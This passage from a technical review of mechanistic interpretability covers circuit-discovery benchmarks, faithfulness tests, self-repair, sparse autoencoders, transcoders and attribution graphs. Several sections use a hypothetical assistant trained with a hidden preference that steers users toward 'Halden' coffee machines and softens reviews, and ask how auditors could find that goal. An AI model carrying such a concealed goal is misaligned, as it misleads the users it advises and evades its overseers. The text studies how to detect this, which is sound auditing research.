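Until recently, each team chose its own tasks and scores for testing its method. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its four tasks are the name task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from an existing test called ARC. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), plus a small transformer that researchers trained to contain a known circuit for the name task.

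One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The main score is the average gap between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's, so 0 is best. The table shows selected results, with dashes where running the method would have taken too much compute.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Names, Llama 3.1 | Easy science, Llama 3.1 | Hard science, Llama 3.1 |
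|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching of every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Mask learning | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average. Activation patching did badly on Qwen, although it measures each edge's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because they had to run it on fewer examples, but they also point out that the effects of changing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

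The right-hand columns matter most for the question of goals. The gap almost disappears on the name task in Llama but is clearly larger on the science questions, where averaging the gradients doesn't improve on plain EAP. The science questions are the closest the benchmark comes to ordinary use of a language model, though each still has a one-letter answer.

In the transformer with a known circuit, the researchers could check directly whether a method ranks true edges above false ones. On this test, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, EAP-IG scored 0.81 with blended activations and 0.71 with blended inputs. Activation patching scored 0.28, which is worse than chance. This is only one small model, but the method that led the benchmark overall was not the best at finding the true edges in the only case where they are known.

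The other track tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside a model. For example, the sum 17 + 25 involves carrying a 1, and 30 + 47 doesn't. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carry, copying that part of the second run into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best results generally came from a method that uses the hypothesised variable to learn which directions to copy. For the position of the right option in the colour questions, the output matched the prediction 93% of the time at the best layer of Llama and 96% in Gemma. For the carry, the best figures were 66% in Llama and 46% in Gemma. One possible reason is that these models don't add by carrying, which would fit the mixture of partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found.

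In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) later compared several methods on the name task in GPT-2 small. Their software library, CircuitKIT, includes 13 search algorithms. Finding and evaluating a circuit took 66 seconds with EAP, 87 with EAP-IG and 3,322 with ACDC. EAP and EAP-IG each recovered 9 of 15 well-known heads from the hand-made circuit, and ACDC recovered 2. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to ACDC, because it forced the algorithm's result into a fixed number of nodes. Still, most researchers would start with a gradient method because it is so much faster.

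### A search on current models

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) applied EAP-IG to a less mechanical task, studying how a model predicts whether a living or a lifeless thing should come next. After "The victim was examined by the", a person such as a doctor is likely, while after "The victim was blinded by the", something like a light fits better. They studied GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3).

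Since many continuations are reasonable, they took the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtracted the average for a similar number of nouns for inanimate things. EAP-IG then found circuits that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. Qwen's circuit contained 1.74% of the model's edges, and the other models' circuits contained 7% to 13%. Much of the computation was in MLPs, from the first layer to the later ones. Although the circuits were large, removing the 20 highest-ranked edges almost eliminated the effect in every model, while removing 20 other edges reduced it much less.

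The circuits worked less well outside the original task. With sentences from another dataset and names in place of the common nouns, the full models were right 84% to 94% of the time, but the circuits were right only 5% to 52% of the time. Changing only the sentences or only the nouns usually reduced the circuits' accuracy less. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found a circuit for behaviour that depends on animacy, but not *the* circuit for animacy. A goal is at least as broad as animacy, so a search on one kind of prompt could easily find a similarly narrow circuit.

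### What a contrast pair has to hold fixed

The animacy researchers first looked for existing sentences to use. One collection had pairs such as "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture". These differ only in the last word, which the model is supposed to predict, so the two prompts are identical and there is nothing to patch.

So the researchers built their own. GPT-5.4 suggested combinations of nouns and verbs, which the researchers inspected and used to fill a template, producing 20,000 sentence pairs. They used another language model to filter out implausible sentences, which left 16,305 pairs. They then removed pairs containing a noun or verb that at least one of the models being studied splits into several tokens, which left 9,532. Each model preferred the right kind of noun in both sentences for only 45% to 50% of these. The search used 500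 of the clearest cases, so the resulting circuits describe how the models succeed and don't explain their many failures.

Seth and colleagues say the difficulty of constructing good prompt pairs is the main practical reason circuit discovery has largely been confined to standard tasks. Computing time is now a minor obstacle by comparison, at least for models of a few billion parameters. EAP and EAP-IG subtract activations position by position, so the two prompts must have the same number of tokens, with the important words in the same places. CircuitKIT can generate altered prompts by swapping names or other words, or by reversing who did what to whom. But the prompts that matter for safety may contain nothing suitable to swap or reverse, and Seth and colleagues recommend that users write their own altered versions of those. CircuitKIT also includes a test of instruction following, but only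 for evaluation, because the test has no natural contrast pairs.

One of their examples is a broad disposition, the tendency of a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones and kept 265 of 334 pairs after checking the token counts. The circuit recovered 85% of the difference in refusal. But because they had set the search to keep about 70% of the model's nodes, the circuit contained 256 of 364, which does little to narrow down where refusal happens. Because the pairs differ in what the user asks for, the search also can't separate the components that detect a harmful request from those that produce the refusal.

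Some mask-learning methods need no altered prompts. They look for a small part of the model that still gives the original answer on the clean prompt. This avoids the work of constructing pairs, but as Mueller and colleagues put it, the altered input largely defines the task. Without it, a circuit that reproduces a Halden recommendation would have to include whatever the model uses for English grammar, coffee machines and the user's budget, and nothing would distinguish those components from the ones that create the bias.

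A contrast pair for the Halden goal would therefore have to change the goal while keeping the rest the same, including the product under discussion, the user's wishes and what the assistant believes about each machine. The obvious candidates all change at least one of these as well. If the second prompt asks about rice cookers, the goal may be inactive, but the search will also return the components that distinguish rice cookers from coffee machines. If the second prompt contains a worse review of the Halden, an honest assistant would change its recommendation too, so the search may find only the components that weigh reviews.

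It would be easy to write two system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that match token for token, except that one tells the assistant to promote Halden and the other names a rival. The search might well find a neat circuit, which would show how the model reads a goal from its instructions and acts on it. If training has put the goal into the weights, the model doesn't have to read it from the prompt, and the goal could depend on quite different components.

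Researchers could avoid these problems by comparing two copies of the assistant, giving both the same prompts and patching activations from one into the other. But a copy from before the Halden training would differ in more than the goal, for example in the tone of its replies. A better choice would be a second copy that the developer trains on the same conversations, with the recommendations spread evenly over many brands. Even then, the two copies might store the same information in different directions, so a patch could disrupt the model without revealing anything about the goal.

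## Testing whether a circuit is faithful

A search algorithm always returns some circuit, whether or not the result means anything, so researchers have to test what they find. Usually they run the circuit on its own. They give the model the clean prompt, replace everything outside the circuit with activations from the altered prompt, and measure how much of the score is left:

faithfulness = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

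The clean score is the full model's score on the clean prompt. The corrupted score is the model's score when every component, including those in the circuit, takes its activation from the altered prompt. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 4 in the full model, −1 with every activation replaced, and 3 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than the model with every activation replaced. Wang and colleagues left out the corrupted score and divided the circuit's 3.10 by the full model's 3.56 to get their 87%.

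The average can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose two prompts both have a clean score of 4 and a corrupted score of −1. The circuit scores 0 on the first, a faithfulness of 0.2, and 6 on the second, a faithfulness of 1.4. The average is again 0.8, but the circuit makes Mary and John equally likely on the first prompt and favors Mary more strongly than the model does on the second.

Faithfulness is also too easy to achieve with a large circuit, since the whole model always scores 1. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether their circuit was complete and minimal. A complete circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, and a minimal circuit contains no unnecessary components. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If it lacks a backup head that becomes active only when another head fails, an ordinary faithfulness test will not reveal the gap. To check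 for completeness, researchers can remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model and see whether performance drops equally in both.

### How to remove the rest of the model

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Researchers have to decide whether to remove whole nodes or single edges, and whether to do so at every word or only where the circuit doesn't use the component. They also have to choose what replaces the removed activation, usually zeros (zero ablation), an average over many prompts (mean ablation) or the value from one altered prompt (resample ablation).

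Wang and colleagues got their 87% by replacing whole heads with averages at particular words. When Miller and colleagues removed single edges instead, the scores were much higher. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only for whole nodes. Removing components at every word also lowered the scores. Removing single edges at particular words, which best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about their circuit, gave a median well above 100%. The scores also depended on how many prompts were used to compute the average.

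The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the percentages were calculated. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 7, and the circuit's are 3 and 5. Both average 4, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average. But if we calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 300% and 71%, which average 186%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the name task, where some prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

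Some of these choices follow from the claim being tested. If the circuit is a set of edges, researchers should remove edges. The replacement value is harder to choose because it partly determines the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of the transformer's edges carries only the position of each character. Resample ablation leaves the positions intact because they are the same in the altered prompt, so the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation erases the positions and the program fails, so the edge looks essential.

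This explains the odd result from ACDC on such models. Conmy and colleagues had defined the right circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, but searched with resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly. Similarly, in the name task, zero ablation should give a circuit that includes whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation should give one that leaves it out.

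Researchers can also run the test in the opposite direction. For animacy, Punzo and colleagues started with the altered prompt and patched in the circuit's edges from the clean run. Miller and colleagues point out that the clean signal can then spread from the circuit to other components and reach the output through them. The 85% that the animacy circuits recovered is therefore not directly comparable with the 87% for the name circuit.

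### Heads that cover for each other

Redundant heads are a problem here too, because they look useless when researchers test them one at a time. Suppose heads A and B both find the right name, each with a signal worth 3 logits, and a later layer passes on only the larger signal. The score stays at 3 if we remove only one head and falls to 0 if we remove both. ACDC would drop the connection from whichever head it tested first, then keep the connection from the other because removing that too would bring the score to 0.

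In self-repair, removing one component changes what another does. The backup is even harder to see in this case, because it contributes little until the first component is removed. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small behave this way. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same phenomenon in whole layers, in experiments on how language models recall facts. When the researchers removed one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so would be an obvious explanation for the backups.

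Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from models of several families and sizes while running them on ordinary training text. The models still compensated for the missing heads, so self-repair is not limited to artificial tasks. On average they made up for only part of a head's effect, but the amount varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Part of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, this step amplifies the rest. Another part came from small groups of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output, and whose cancelling effect weakens when the head is removed.

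A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head does little in normal operation. The amount of repair differs between prompts, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed factor. They can remove groups of heads together, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly.

### Statistical tests of known circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these requirements into statistical tests. A circuit passes their equivalence test if it outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of the prompts. In the independence test, they remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the full model's scores. For minimality, they add random paths to the circuit and check whether removing any of the original edges matters as little as removing an edge from one of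 those paths.

Two circuits that researchers had compiled into small transformers passed all three tests. Of the four circuits from trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The name and greater-than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the name circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

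These tests are very strict, so the failures are less serious than they sound. Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. They contain the important edges, but also many unnecessary ones.

Passing a test can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. The circuit that scored 0 and 6 where the model scored 4 would pass, since it outscores the model exactly half the time. For equivalence and independence, a pass only means that the test found no significant difference or relationship, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

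Beating random edges is a much weaker test. At the size where Punzo and colleagues' animacy circuits reached 85%, random circuits did 86 to 94 percentage points worse. Repeating the search on different samples also returned mostly the same edges. Yet these same circuits did badly on new sentences and nouns. Beating random circuits shows that a circuit has something to do with the prompts it came from, but it is only weak evidence of a general mechanism.

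### More than one answer

A circuit that passes every test might not be the only one that does. In the example with heads A and B, a circuit with either head alone is perfectly faithful. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) cites recent work showing that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task in a language model.

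The same circuit can also fit several algorithms. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the repeated name always belongs to the person who gives something. A signal that steers the model away from "John" could mean "this name has come up before" or "this person is the giver". If a researcher patches in the signal from a sentence where Mary is the giver and her name is repeated, the answer changes as expected under either reading. Separating the two readings requires a prompt in which the giver's name isn't the only one repeated. When Wang and colleagues repeated "Mary" in an extra sentence and kept John as the giver, the model made many more mistakes, which favours the first reading.

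This problem is called non-identifiability, meaning the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. More interventions don't always solve it. In small networks, an algorithm can match several parts of the network equally well, with every intervention turning out as predicted.

How much a second faithful circuit would matter depends on what the explanation is for. If a developer only wants to predict or change a behaviour, any circuit that lets them do so reliably is enough. An auditor who wants to claim that the model has no other way of producing the behaviour also needs to rule out other faithful circuits, because any such circuit would be one.

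Researchers can't check every candidate circuit, because the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small form 2 to the power of 32,491 possible subgraphs, a number with almost 10,000 digits. A clever algorithm might not need to check each one, but there are mathematical limits to what such algorithms can do. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) prove that understanding a network through its circuits remains computationally hard even when many of the practical obstacles are absent. They also prove that the task is inapproximable, so researchers can't avoid the problem by accepting answers that are guaranteed to be nearly right. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the question in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* because many proposed applications of neural networks depend on whether circuit discovery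 is feasible.

Hardness proofs usually concern the worst case. They don't show that a method like EAP-IG will fail on a particular language model, and trained models may well have structure that makes the search easier. But a fast search can't guarantee that it has found the smallest circuit. If it returns one with 500 edges, a different one with 50 might do as well. The greater-than circuit is a mild example, since it stood for some time before Shi and colleagues found that half of its edges could be removed.

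### Circuits that fail on variants of their own task

People decide which examples count as one task, but a model may handle those examples in different ways. Search algorithms normally average an edge's score over all the examples and return a single circuit, so they cannot show such differences. Rai and colleagues tested how much this averaging hides by giving a search two tasks at once.

One of their mixtures combined sums like "10 + 50 =" with questions about objects in boxes. A prompt might place a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model must then output what box D contains. The researchers ran EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and kept the top 5% of edges. The circuit found on sums alone scored 0.92 on sums and −0.17 on boxes. The circuit found on boxes alone scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on sums. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes.

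The search had largely combined two circuits, though a researcher who saw only the last two numbers might well conclude that the model has one mechanism for both tasks. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% appeared only in the circuit for sums, 55% only in the circuit for boxes and 28% in both.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks (the name task, boxes, addition and continuing a repeated sequence) by, for instance, changing the number of people in a sentence or switching from active to passive voice. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant and 200 to test it on a related variant. A circuit failed if it was less faithful on the related variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than chance could explain.

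In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants compared across three models, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. In Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

The totals mostly describe the box task, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, while the circuits for repeated sequences transferred both ways in all nine of their pairs. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are good evidence of separate mechanisms. The 86 pairs that transferred in only one direction are more ambiguous, because in many of them the circuit for a harder variant may simply contain the circuit for the easier one. The overlap in edges was also not much higher when both circuits transferred than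 when neither did. Shared edges made up a median of 54% of all edges in the two circuits in the first case and 45% in the second.

To address this, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before searching for circuits. Their program records which edges matter for each prompt, groups prompts with similar patterns and then finds one circuit per group. The groups separated the variants well in all seven of the clearest pairs. In four of these, the resulting circuits also clearly covered different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker split. Random groups produced such a split in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the sorted groups were not consistently better than random ones.

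The researchers also gave the program the expected number of variants, which made its task easier. The program uses the same attribution scores as the search, so an error in those scores could affect both steps. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about the model that someone still has to interpret, which seems right given these results.

### When the better circuit gets the lower score

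A faithfulness score is supposed to help researchers choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence between the circuit's probabilities and the full model's. On another 100 prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for the greater-than task, a valid year. If the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts, they called this a misranking.

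Their first test used no search algorithms. For fourteen tasks with a known circuit, they made alternative circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them with others from the rest of the model. Four of the known circuits came from published work on trained language models, including the name and greater-than circuits. The other ten came from small transformers that researchers had built with known mechanisms. Under resample ablation, between 0.7% and 16.3% of comparisons between the alternatives were wrong, depending on the task.

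The score could be wrong much more often with other replacement values. On the greater-than task, its error rate rose from 4.4% with resample ablation to 53.4% with zero ablation, about the same as choosing between the circuits at random. When the score was wrong under zero ablation, the circuit it favoured was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts than the other circuit.

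Geng and colleagues then ran real search methods 30 times each per task and compared the circuits that each method produced. On the four language-model tasks with resample ablation, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 15.9% of comparisons for EAP, 24.4% for EAP-IG, 20.6% for ACDC and 13.2% for a mask-learning method. Scores based on logits or probabilities had similar problems, and sometimes all three types of score ranked the worse circuit higher.

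Most of these mistakes were small, however. The circuits the score wrongly favoured were worse by only one or two percentage points on average. With 100 new prompts and three altered prompts for each, one point is three answers out of 300, so some of the misrankings may be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for the larger losses under mean and zero ablation.

Geng and colleagues think the cause is what they call context distortion. The test replaces the activations of components outside the circuit, but components inside the circuit still receive those activations as input. The circuit may therefore be running on inputs that never occur in the intact model, and the circuit that performs best on them gets the higher score. Shi and colleagues had seen something similar in the name and greater-than tasks, where removing just the circuit did more damage than replacing all of the model's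 activations with those from the altered prompt, perhaps because mixing activations from two prompts disrupts the model more than running it entirely on the wrong one.

To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misrankings that persisted on new prompts and restored some of the intact model's signals without changing the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that made the score rank the better circuit higher. They could repair 60 cases by restoring only about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component.

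They tried up to 50 sets of signals per case, so some of the repairs could have been luck. To guard against this, they required each repair to work on the held-out prompts too, which reduced the number from 72 to 60 at the 5% level. This is decent evidence that the altered surroundings contribute to the errors, at least in the selected cases.

Restoring signals to a circuit may give it information that it would never have computed itself, so the procedure doesn't give researchers a better score. Geng and colleagues present it only as a diagnosis. They suggest that future methods should record which outside inputs a circuit depends on and test whether the components that supply them belong in the circuit. They also acknowledge that matching the model's answers doesn't prove that a circuit uses the model's mechanism, so even their better circuits may misrepresent how the model works.

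Their results also suggest that passing a minimality test doesn't ensure that a circuit matches the full model. The published circuit for Python documentation had passed Shi and colleagues' minimality test but gave the full model's answer on only 34% of the new prompts, while the name circuit, which had failed that test, agreed with the model on 99%.

### Testing a circuit for a goal

For the name task, researchers can at least compare a new circuit with the one worked out by hand. They have no such reference for the Halden preference. Even if the company had deliberately trained the preference into its assistant, it would not know which components are responsible.

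Suppose the outside team reports a Halden circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85. If the team's prompts included both gift lists and review summaries, the search may have joined two unrelated habits, as it did with sums and boxes. That circuit would score just as well as one for a single goal. The team therefore can't use faithfulness to find out what it most wants to know, which is whether the circuit reflects a goal or a collection of habits.

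Finding a circuit using only gift lists and testing it on review summaries would be more informative. If the circuit also accounted for the softened reviews, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the circuit for the first object in a list does poorly on the eighth, and nobody would say the model has a different purpose for each.

The team would also have to decide what to substitute for the outputs of components outside the circuit. Averages would preserve a preference that is always active, so a circuit could reproduce the bias without containing the components that create it. Zeros would erase the preference, but also much of what the assistant needs to write a sentence. When Geng and colleagues compared circuits from real searches on language models, zeros led to more misrankings than the other replacements.

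The team could also remove the circuit and see whether the assistant stops favouring Halden. If the assistant still favours Halden, the circuit may be wrong, or other components may have taken over its role. If it stops, the team still has to check that it can compare coffee machines sensibly, because a model that can no longer give advice won't recommend Halden either.

An auditor would probably most like to hear that the assistant has no hidden preference, or that removing this circuit would eliminate it. Both claims require completeness, and without a reference circuit the team has little evidence for either. The team could more easily show that the circuit captures at least part of the preference. It could use the circuit to predict which new conversations will tilt towards Halden and which won't, including cases nobody would expect from reading the assistant's earlier replies, and then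 run those conversations to test the predictions.

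## Tracing circuits through learned features

Even a faithful circuit explains little if nobody can say what its components do. Wang and colleagues could explain what most of the heads in the name task do, but such explanations are usually much harder to find because a single head or MLP layer does many unrelated jobs and most neurons are polysemantic.

Probes get around this, but only for concepts that a researcher has already thought of. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) wanted units that were small enough to understand and that nobody had to guess in advance, so they built their circuits out of features, which a second network learns from the model's activations.

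### Sparse autoencoders

The second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites an activation *x* as a sum,

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + ε.

Each *v* is a direction that stays the same for every input, and each *f* is a number that gives how active that feature is on this particular input. The vector *b* is a constant, and ε is the error, meaning whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Marks and colleagues gave their SAEs 64 times as many features as the activation has coordinates. Training then minimises

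‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*fᵢ*|,

where *x̂* is the sum without the error. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises activity, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with only a few features. If networks really do store concepts in superposition, with few of them active at once, this should recover the overlapping directions.

The training objective doesn't reward features for being meaningful. After training, people find out what a feature responds to, mostly by reading the passages of text on which it is most active. However, crowdworkers rated Marks and colleagues' features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. Reconstruction errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

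### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. They treated each feature and each SAE error as a node and estimated the nodes' effects with integrated gradients, much as EAP-IG does for edges. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. With neurons as nodes, it took about 1,500 to explain half.

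That comparison makes the features look better than they are, because an error node counts as only one node but is a whole vector of unexplained information. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Error nodes can also make a worse SAE look better, because it leaves more information in its errors, and its circuits can then seem smaller and more faithful. The circuit that Marks and colleagues labelled by hand was far from complete. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does", it had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Its parts still made sense. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others mark the end of the clause, and others promote a particular verb form.

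Features of this kind can help remove an unwanted cue. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier mostly learned gender. On balanced data, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. A person then went through the features in the classifier's circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. After some retraining, accuracy reached 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

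The person didn't need examples of female professors or male nurses, or to know beforehand that gender was the problem. This matters for the Halden assistant, because nobody has examples in which only its goal is different. For the classifier, Marks and colleagues needed no contrast pairs, because they measured the effect of setting each feature to zero. But a feature for feminine pronouns is easy to recognise as irrelevant to someone's profession, while one that slightly favours quiet coffee machines might look like good advice.

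A separate project applied the idea to a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so the researchers placed only four in the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and used mask learning to choose the features. One of their circuits had a faithfulness of 95% with fewer than 20 features and no error nodes. The tasks were narrow: the name task, subject-verb agreement and predicting the output of short Python programs.

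In one of the Python tasks, a program looks up a name in a dictionary, and the model has to predict whether this causes an error. The circuit relied on features for repeated tokens, so the model treats a name as present in the dictionary if it has come up before. To test this, the researchers repeated a missing name elsewhere in the program, and the full model failed to predict the error. This is a good test because the circuit correctly predicted a mistake in the full model.

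These circuits are small partly because of how the method is designed. Replacing features with their averages leaves out everything that stays constant across the prompts, such as the fact that the text is Python. The SAEs are also placed at only four depths, so the circuit shows which information is present at each depth but not how the layers in between compute it. At the extreme, a single SAE on the last layer could reproduce the model's answers very well while explaining almost nothing about how the model computes them.

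### From autoencoders to transcoders

SAEs describe the activations before and after an MLP, but not the MLP itself. A feature before the MLP typically affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that this feature activates some later feature on one prompt. But on another prompt it might have no effect on the later feature, and English surnames might activate that later feature too. A researcher would have to keep testing prompts to find out.

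Their solution is the transcoder, a wide network with sparse activity that learns to do the MLP's job. Given the MLP's input *x*, it computes

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ) and TC(*x*) = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *z* is the activity of one feature. Training minimises

‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ Σ *zᵢ*.

A transcoder is much like an SAE, except that it is trained to predict the MLP's output rather than to reproduce its own input.

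Each feature *i* now has a direction *eᵢ* that it reads from and a direction *dᵢ* that it writes to. At a single token position, its direct contribution to a later feature *j* is

*zᵢ* × (*dᵢ* · *eⱼ*).

The first factor depends on the prompt, but the second depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. A researcher can compare *eⱼ* with the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary to see which would activate the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". Transcoder features also seemed no less interpretable than SAE features. When the researchers judged 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

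Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, took this further at Anthropic with the cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

*ŷ*(ℓ) = Σ *W*(*k*→ℓ) *a*(*k*), summed over *k* = 1 to ℓ,

where *a*(*k*) holds the activities of the features that read at layer *k*. The training objective is

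Σ ‖*ŷ*(ℓ) − *y*(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* ‖*Wᵢ*‖ *aᵢ*),

with the first sum over layers and the second over all features. Here *y*(ℓ) is the real MLP output, ‖*Wᵢ*‖ is the overall size of what feature *i* writes, and *c* is a constant. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how active they are.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several layers, produce shorter circuits than ordinary transcoders. When a model is asked to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders show what appears to be a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders merge these into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features and a Denmark feature reinforce one another across layers, and if the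 real model does this too, the shorter graph leaves it out.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues use these features to trace how a model produces one token on one prompt. For example, they trace how their 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

Researchers first replace the model's MLPs with the cross-layer transcoder. The resulting replacement model is only an approximation, and small errors in early layers grow in later ones. So for each prompt, they measure the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction at every layer and token, and add it back as an error node. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but because the error nodes guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

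They also record the attention pattern, which is how much weight each head gives to each earlier position, and the numbers by which the model's normalisation steps divide the stream to control its size. They keep both fixed at their values from the original run.

With the attention weights and normalisation factors frozen, the remaining connections are linear. A head's values change in proportion to the residual stream, but its attention weights don't. Once those weights are constant, the head only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. Normalisation becomes division by a constant. The transcoder has replaced the MLPs, which were the other nonlinear part. Each feature still stays at zero below a threshold, but its input is a plain sum.

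The edge from a feature *s* to a feature *t* is therefore

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s*→*t*),

where *a*ₛ is the activity of *s*, and *w* adds up every route from *s* to *t* that doesn't pass through another feature. Suppose one feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activity of 3 and a weight of −0.2. They contribute 2 and −0.6. If an error node adds 0.3, the total input is 1.7, and there is nothing else to explain. Without freezing, each feature's effect would depend on all the others, and there would be no single right way to divide the total among them.

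Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths. They take the absolute values of the edges, scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, and compute

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …,

where *A* is now the table of scaled edges, *A*² covers paths with two steps, and so on. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes out of ten.

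The researchers then read what is left and group similar features into "supernodes". Three different features respond to the word "Digital", for example, but all that matters here is that the word starts with D. In the simplified graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for writing their first letter, and these lead to features for writing "DAG".

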